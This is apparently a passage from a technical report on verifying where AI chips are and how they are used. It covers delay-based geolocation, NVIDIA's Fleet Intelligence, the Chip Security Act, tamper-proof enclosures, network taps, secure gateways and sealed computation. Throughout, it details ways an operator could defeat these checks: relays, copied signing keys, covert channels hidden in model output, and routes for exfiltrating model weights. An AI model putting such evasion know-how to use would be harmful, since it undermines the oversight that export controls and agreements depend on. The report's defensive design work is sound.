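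One of the 169 landmarks that responded was registered in the wrong place. Its round trip took under a millisecond, which is physically impossible over the distance to its registered location. The researchers chose the location that agreed with the most landmarks and discarded the landmarks that disagreed. This works for occasional mistakes, but an attacker who controlled enough landmarks could cause a false location to be chosen.

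The test also measured the delay to the server, with nobody trying to cheat. The researchers tie the measurements to the GPU's certificate with a hash, so nobody can alter them later. But the hash does not show that the GPU itself answered the timed messages. A server in the declared place could answer them while a GPU elsewhere supplied the rest of the certificate.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that, in practice, network delay can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels 32 km and back over fibre in only 0.32 ms, so this accuracy requires a nearby landmark and a signing time that varies very little. It would be more than enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not enough to tell a guarded data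 centre from a private room across town, which is what a Proof of Cloud is meant to do.

O'Gara and colleagues identify two sources of error: converting each delay into a distance and combining those distances into one location. They mention a technique by Kohls and Diaz that starts with a guessed location and adjusts it step by step until it best fits the measurements. This kind of estimate helps find chips that need a closer look, but a fast private cable can make it wrong. The set of places that light could have reached in time is a better basis for an accusation. O'Gara and colleagues regard network measurements as a supplement to other evidence and not sufficient alone.

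A chip could also measure its own distance from a landmark. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes security hardware that would contact the landmark without identifying itself, work out the chip's location and report only that it was in a permitted area. The owner would reveal less, but the Verifier would have to trust the hardware to resist tampering by the owner, who has no access to the clock when the landmark does the timing.

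### What NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence checks

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's tool for reporting where chips are, began as software for keeping data centres running smoothly. The operator installs a program called an agent on each server. In the version whose source code NVIDIA (2026) released in April, the agent collects data on each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, workload, memory and errors, and on the server's processor, disks, network and drivers. It sends this data to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The agent can read settings but not change them.

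The GPU signs only part of this. According to NVIDIA's technical description, the agent collects the GPU's signed report on its firmware and configuration once a day or whenever the operator asks, and NVIDIA's attestation service returns a pass or fail. Fleet Intelligence offers this check for Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but only monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

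In NVIDIA's instructions, a server's location is a label that the operator assigns. According to the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the operator groups servers into "compute zones", which may be data centres, states or countries. A new server is "Unassigned" until the operator places it in a zone. NVIDIA's *Usage*, a guide to the agent's commands, shows that the operator can also type in the zone when enrolling a server, and can stop the server from reporting altogether with a single command.

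None of these documents explains how the software uses network delay. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that an NVIDIA official said in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers run by NVIDIA. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* says the result gives an indication of the country.

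An auditor therefore needs to know which part of the system answers the timed messages. If the GPU signs each reply, a relay can't make the GPU seem closer than it is. If only the agent answers, an operator could have an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur reply promptly and forward the daily attestation request to a GPU in Shenzhen. The GPU's signature would be genuine, and a few extra milliseconds wouldn't matter for a check that runs once a day. A compute zone typed in by the operator is not evidence of location.

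### From an optional tool to a requirement

When NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. It became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

The first reported obligation came in early November 2026 and applied to cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official NVIDIA partners, who get preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relies on a Bloomberg report, adds that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

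On 30 November NVIDIA went further and said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States. NVIDIA said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA also said it would continue its own checks at customers' sites.

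The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, a Bloomberg report, says the announcement came a day before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face House committees about chips reaching China. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) says NVIDIA had not said when the requirement would start, which generations of chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. The present software can't attest Hopper chips, so it would not be enough if the requirement covered them.

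### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A July 2025 draft, published as the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have the Secretary of Commerce issue standards for those mechanisms.

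A version of the bill quoted by Avellar and Grunewald calls for whatever location-verification techniques are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, and does not prescribe network delay.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, the latest action listed in FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *Chip Security Act* (2025). In July its supporters expected to add it to the Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report on Senator Banks's website. The contents of the defence bill were still under discussion at the end of November, when House minority leader Hakeem Jeffries said that it should include restrictions on technology reaching China, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports. NVIDIA's requirement is therefore a condition of doing business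 with the company, which could change or withdraw the requirement without a vote.

### Smuggling, cost and backdoors

Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smuggled GPUs provide around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, but criminal cases since then make that hard to maintain. El Español reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth over $300 million to China with shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore. If the accusation is right, a registry and a delay check would have flagged those servers when they failed to answer from either country.

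The check is also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The network would cost $25 to $125 per GPU each year if spread over the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers. BIS has too few staff to visit every data centre, so it could use delay measurements to decide which ones to inspect.

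NVIDIA has objected that location checks are not foolproof. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* replies that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This is a good argument if each chip has to sign with a key that is hard to extract. But if the software accepts answers from the agent alone, faking thousands of locations may take little more work than faking one.

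Supporters add that reliable checks could allow more trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues in *The Chip Security Act* that without them, BIS must choose between restricting exports broadly, which drives customers to Chinese chips, and approving sales that smugglers can exploit.

China's government sees the technology as a threat. In *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a report that China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator said that American experts, whom the quoted passage does not name, had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA says its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

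A delay check needs none of these, since the chip only has to sign a nonce. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. The clause limits what the law could require, but it would not reassure a foreign customer who distrusts the manufacturer.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features could give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. The risk depends on the design. A small, published program that signs nonces adds little for an attacker to exploit, though an operator who keeps a cluster off the internet for security would have to open a network connection to the landmarks. Fleet Intelligence sends out much more data than a location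 check needs, including how hard each GPU is working. A foreign cloud company could reasonably object to having to give its supplier that information to prove where its chips are.

### Renting a chip without moving it

A company in China can rent a chip abroad over the internet instead of smuggling one in. A GPU in Kuala Lumpur would still respond to every landmark on time while training a model for a customer in Shenzhen. The location report would be correct, but the customer would have the computing power that the export controls were meant to deny.

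The Commerce Department announced a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later, according to TecnoAndroid. The rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that serves customers in countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that NVIDIA then stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January 2026 but stalled in the Senate. NVIDIA says it is applying the new rules worldwide and supports legislation to give them a firmer legal basis.

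Enforcing the rule requires evidence about customers, which distance measurements cannot provide. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies check who owns and controls their customers, and that auditors compare the computing power each customer receives with its declared use. Shell companies make these checks difficult, as they do when the chips themselves are sold.

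## Closing the physical routes to another device

No time limit rules out a helper device close enough to answer in time, such as an identical GPU in the next rack. A Verifier with access to the building can cut the connection to that device or record everything that crosses it.

### Why cutting the network is not enough

Parno considered several ways to isolate a computer during a check. The user could unplug its cables, or the user's checking device could block the Ethernet socket with a plug and jam the wireless network. But an attacker who has another machine with a genuine TPM can defeat this isolation by extracting that chip's private key. If he gives the malware on the user's computer the key, the chip's certificate and a list of approved measurements, the malware can imitate the other TPM perfectly without connecting to it.

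Suppose the Verifier has recorded server 17's key and accepts no other, and the operator has replaced server 17 with a different machine.

| | Server 17's key is still secret | The operator has copied server 17's key |
|---|---|---|
| Network open | Passes: the stand-in forwards the challenge to server 17 | Passes: the stand-in signs the answer itself |
| Network cut | Fails | Passes: the stand-in signs the answer itself |

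Isolation must therefore be combined with key protection. The network needs to stay cut only while the challenge runs, but the key must have stayed secret since the factory put it into the chip. For an Intel processor, the reset that Sakurai recommends on arrival would make earlier copies of the key useless, provided that an inspector watches the reset and nobody opens the machine afterwards. A timed checksum or memory challenge needs no key, but it depends entirely on keeping other processors out.

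### Hardwired channels

Parno's strongest option, a port wired directly to the security chip, would give the user almost no chance to make a mistake and would need no stored secret or software updates. The main drawback is that manufacturers would have to agree on the connector.

Parno also considered a physical button that starts an approved program, which then connects the checking device to the TPM. Malware can't press the button, but the user has to press it before plugging in the checking device. Otherwise malware could answer first, and the device couldn't detect that nobody had pressed the button.

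Another option uses a feature of Intel and AMD processors that starts a small program in a protected environment and sends its measurement to the TPM. If the processor also sent the measurement to an outside connector, the checking device could confirm that the right program was running. This design needs a new port as well, because software controls the ordinary ones.

All of these measures defend against malware. An operator with physical custody could rewire the port or the button to a different chip, so the channel also needs an enclosure that reveals or prevents rewiring.

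### Enclosures and flexHEG

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposed way for AI developers to prove how they use their accelerators without revealing their models. A small "guarantee processor", whose design is open to public inspection, monitors the accelerator, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. Petrie and Aarne (2025) compare several kinds of enclosure in *Part II* of a three-part report on the idea.

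| Enclosure | How it works | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Seals and cameras show that somebody has opened it | Somebody has to look, and attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals |
| Key derived from the wall | The device computes its secret key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the wall, so breaking the wall destroys the key | Computing the key can take seconds, too slow to catch some attacks, and the key is exposed while in use |
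| Tamper-responding | Battery-powered sensors detect a break-in and trigger a response | A false alarm could destroy an honest operator's hardware |

To prevent impersonation, a tamper-responding enclosure only has to erase the signing key. An agreement that limits future use of the chips may also require the enclosure to disable the accelerator, for example by discharging capacitors through it. Petrie and Aarne mention nanothermite, which would burn the chip.

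Cooling makes AI accelerators awkward to enclose. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall without leaving an opening for a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam for air, or a heat exchanger that keeps the internal liquid in a closed loop.

Repairs are another difficulty. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year mentioned earlier, an enclosure with 72 GPUs has about an 80 per cent chance of losing at least one within five years. Its owner would have to include spares or ask an inspector to open it. Smaller enclosures need fewer repairs but have to fit each model of accelerator more closely.

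Only four devices on sale had the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such enclosures, and all were security processors, not AI accelerators. Nobody has publicly broken those four, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably compromise the best enclosures available. The enclosure still adds to the cost of attacking each device, which matters because an operator who wants to cheat on a large scale has to open many devices without leaving a trace.

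FlexHEG could also block relays with an "interlock", a component through which all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass. The server's network card could be adapted or replaced to do this. The interlock would encrypt outgoing data with a key shared only with approved devices, so an undeclared GPU could not read a challenge forwarded by the operator. Encrypting everything that an H100 sends over NVLink would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of its computing power. An approved device can still help another approved device, and an attacker who breaks into one gets the keys of every device that sends data to it.

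Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier AI development. Devices added to existing servers could arrive sooner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof server enclosures and suitable network taps among the equipment that engineers still have to design.

### Network taps

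A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. The operator can still forward a challenge over the tapped cable, but then has to explain the traffic afterwards. On optical fibre, the tap can be a passive splitter, two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light goes each way. Copper cables can't be split like this, so a tap has to receive the electrical signal and resend it, which is difficult at the speeds AI servers use.

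Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, finds that the links between a data centre and the outside world are by far the cheapest to tap. A unit of 256 Hopper GPUs serving a large model produces about 385,000 tokens (pieces of text) a second, which is 0.77 gigabits per second at 250 bytes of traffic per token. Even with 100 times as much traffic, the taps for 200,000 GPUs would cost about $885,000, or 0.01 per cent of the price of a $9.3 billion data centre.

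Tapping the optical links between GPUs would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, and the taps could record only random samples. They would miss traffic that stays on copper inside a rack.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a simpler system that measures only the amount and rate of traffic. Such a system could detect someone copying a large model but would probably miss a relay, because a challenge and its answer may total only a few kilobytes.

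### The Secure Gateway Device

With a plain tap, the operator fears that the Verifier's tap will leak customers' data, and the Verifier fears that the operator will hide messages in innocent-looking traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a Secure Gateway Device that addresses both problems without any processor that both sides must trust. The device sits on every link between the computing hardware and the outside world.

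1. The Prover and the Verifier each supply a device that chooses random numbers in advance. The devices exchange hashes of their numbers, reveal the numbers, and combine them bit by bit. If one chose 0110 and the other 1010, the result is 1100. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as one side chose randomly.
2. When a packet of data arrives, the gateway overwrites the parts of its header that the sender could choose freely. It uses the joint random numbers for some of them and sets padding to zero. A table of connections lets it direct the replies correctly.
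3. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes messages hidden in their timing.
4. A processor belonging to the Verifier hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hash out, over a separate fibre.
5. A splitter on that fibre gives the Prover a copy, so that the Prover can recompute the hash and confirm that nothing else has left. The Prover also controls the timing of the hashes, and another splitter lets the Verifier check that they are unaltered.
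6. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes. The Prover supplies the matching data to a closed facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it gives the same output.

A sender can encode data in the headers. A customer who chooses between port 5000 and port 5001 for each connection sends one bit per connection. At 1,000 connections a second, this adds up to about 10 megabytes a day, none of which appears in the contents of the packets.

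Checking random samples works well against large-scale cheating. If the Prover has misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record, however much traffic there is. A relay affects a much smaller share of the records, so random checks could easily miss it. But the Verifier knows when it sent each challenge, so it can always ask for the records from just after each one.

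Some hidden channels remain.

| Channel | Estimated capacity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10 ms window | 19 bits per window on a 100-gigabit link; reordering packets can carry much more | Fix the number and order of packets for each connection |
| Choice of words in the model's output | 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits per second for 200,000 GPUs | Make the model's output exactly repeatable |
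| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit a day for 200,000 GPUs | Investigate unusual failure rates |

The model's output is the largest of these. Small rounding differences can change a model's choice of word, so the closed facility has to tolerate some mismatches, and an operator can hide data among them. At 40 megabits per second, an operator could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how much data could be hidden this way by checking how well an approved computation predicts each output token. Exactly repeatable inference would remove this opportunity to hide data, and DeepSeek has published software for it with little reported loss of speed.

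The gateway should be cheap. Cankaya and colleagues expect building a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts adding comparatively little. The operator also has to store the original data. For 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would take at most 1,260 petabytes a year, or about €22.5 million in hard drives, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre.

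The gateway's traffic scrubbing has so far been tested only in simulation, at about 39 megabits per second, though others have built similar devices that handle 100 gigabits per second.

If a customer's attested TLS connection ends inside a TEE, as it should when the customer distrusts the operator, only encrypted data passes through the gateway. The operator would have to supply the connection's keys later, but the TEE may be designed never to release them. The software in the TEE would need a way to give the keys only to the closed facility.

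### Inspecting and sealing racks

Taps are useful only if no other route leads out of the rack. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these other routes, assuming that the operator may have hidden equipment inside the servers.

| Route | Speed shown or estimated | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radio signals from ordinary memory chips | 300 kilobits per second nearby, 100 through 15 cm of concrete | Sheet-metal enclosure and jamming |
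| Ultrasound through metal | 17 megabits per second through 6 cm of steel | Gaps between racks, and mounts that absorb vibration |
| Power cables | Several megabits per second with hidden hardware, 1 kilobit with software alone | Filters and added electrical noise |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kilobits per second | Grounding, and a tank in which the water falls through air |

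The aim is to reduce total leakage to a few kilobits per second, which costs far less than stopping every leak. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years. MIRI estimates that the materials for a group of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' price. These figures come from three weeks of research, and nobody has built the complete system.

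Hidden optical fibre is as fast as any declared link, so inspectors have to look for it. They can measure radio leakage from outside most racks without interrupting work. Opening a server takes it out of service but may reveal an undeclared disk or transmitter, and X-rays can show differences between a part and a known good one. For the best-hidden devices, a laboratory may have to take the hardware apart completely. Dismantling ten racks at $4 million each could destroy $40 million of equipment.

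If a share $p$ of the servers contains something forbidden, and inspectors always recognise it, inspectors who open $n$ randomly chosen servers will find at least one such server with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. When a tenth of the servers are altered, opening 10 gives a 65 per cent chance and opening 30 gives 96 per cent. If only one server is altered, a random inspection will probably miss it.

After an inspection, seals on the doors and cable connections can show whether anyone has opened the rack. One type uses clear resin filled with reflective particles. Inspectors record the arrangement of the particles, which would be hard to copy. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) treats seals as a useful extra but insufficient against a state. It also calls for cameras or guards to keep a continuous record of who enters the building and which machines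 they touch. Inspectors could steal secrets, so an operator is more likely to accept this monitoring if inspectors work in mixed teams that watch one another.

### Sealed computation

Software can also isolate a workload for a single request, without anyone entering the building. In a proposal called sealed computation, a small component runs beside the AI workload in the same TEE and controls the workload's connections. The customer trusts this component but not the workload.

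1. Request: the customer encrypts the input so that opening it takes both the workload's key and a key held by the trusted component. The request includes a nonce.
2. Sealing: the workload asks the component for the missing key. The component first cuts all of the workload's outside connections, then releases the key and signs a statement of the time, the place and the system's measurements.
3. Unsealing: the workload computes the output and gives the component a hash of it. Only then does the component restore the connections and sign a second statement, which contains the hash.
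4. Response: the workload sends the customer the output and both statements. The customer checks the signatures, the nonce and the measurements, and compares the output with the hash.

The order of the steps prevents the workload from getting help from another machine. Before sealing, the workload can't read the input, so it can't pass it on. While it can read the input, it has no connection. By the time the connections return, the hash has fixed the output, so a better answer from another machine would not match.

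This works only if the TEE keeps the operator from altering the trusted component, reading its key or opening another connection behind it, and the workload cannot break out of its restricted area. The seal must also cover direct links between GPUs. Attestation must prove that the key in step 1 belongs to the genuine component. An operator with a copied attestation key could forge that proof, supply their own key, read the input immediately and send it anywhere, so Parno's objection also applies to sealed computation.

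The seal shows that the work happened inside one TEE, but not which rack the TEE is in, so the customer still has to compare the chip's identity with a record. The workload may also have used less hardware than was available, or returned a prepared reply. A sealed workload can't accept other customers' requests, which makes the method inefficient for a busy service that processes many prompts together.

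### One rack with every outside link tapped

Suppose rack 1 contains four declared servers with 32 H100s in total. Each GPU holds 60 GB of the Verifier's random data and uses its other 20 GB to serve a small model. The operator wants to use the 60 GB for something else and has copied the random data to rack 2, which is 50 metres away, so that the GPUs there can answer the Verifier's challenges.

The Verifier has sealed a timer inside rack 1 and put a gateway on every outside link, including the server management link. Each gateway holds every packet for 10 ms in each direction. A challenge is 1,000 random 16-byte nonces, and answering it requires reading all 60 GB. An honest H100 needs at least 17.9 ms, and the deadline is 20 ms.

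The gateway adds 20 ms of waiting to a forwarded challenge and its answer, on top of signal travel and GPU computing time, so rack 2 misses the deadline however near or fast it is. Without the gateway, the deadline would leave 2.1 ms of slack, far more than a relay to rack 2 needs.

| Route | Result |
|---|---|
| Forwarding the challenge openly through the gateway | Late, and the record shows traffic that the operator can't explain |
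| Hiding the challenge in the model's output | About 20 seconds late |
| Radio or another leak of 5 kilobits per second | About 26 seconds late |
| An undeclared fibre | On time, unless inspectors find it |
| Another GPU in rack 1 | On time, and invisible to the taps |
| A copied signing key in rack 1 | No help with the memory challenge, but it can sign false quotes without any outside traffic |

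Most hidden routes are too slow to relay the challenge because it is so long. It contains 128,000 random bits, so a leak would have to carry at least 6.4 megabits per second to deliver it all within 20 ms. 32 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each can hide only about 6,400 bits per second in their output. Most of the routes in MIRI's survey are also too slow, but ultrasound through steel is fast enough, so the rack still needs its vibration mounts. If the Verifier sent a single 16-byte nonce instead, a leak of 6.4 kilobits per second would be enough. The same would be true if the GPUs generated the 1,000 nonces from one short seed, because the operator could forward the seed.

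To deal with helpers inside the rack, the Verifier challenges all 32 GPUs at once, with different data on each. Together they must read 1,920 GB. An H100 can read at most 67 GB in 20 ms, so at least 29 must take part, and at most three can be missing or busy with other work. An undeclared GPU with faster memory would weaken this result, which is another reason to open some of the servers.

A finer timer might distinguish one server's memory from another's in the same rack. Cankaya's system overview gives a latency of about 70 to 200 nanoseconds for a read from a server's own main memory, and 1 to 2 microseconds for a request to another server. A timer attached directly to the server should detect this difference, but nobody has yet demonstrated this.
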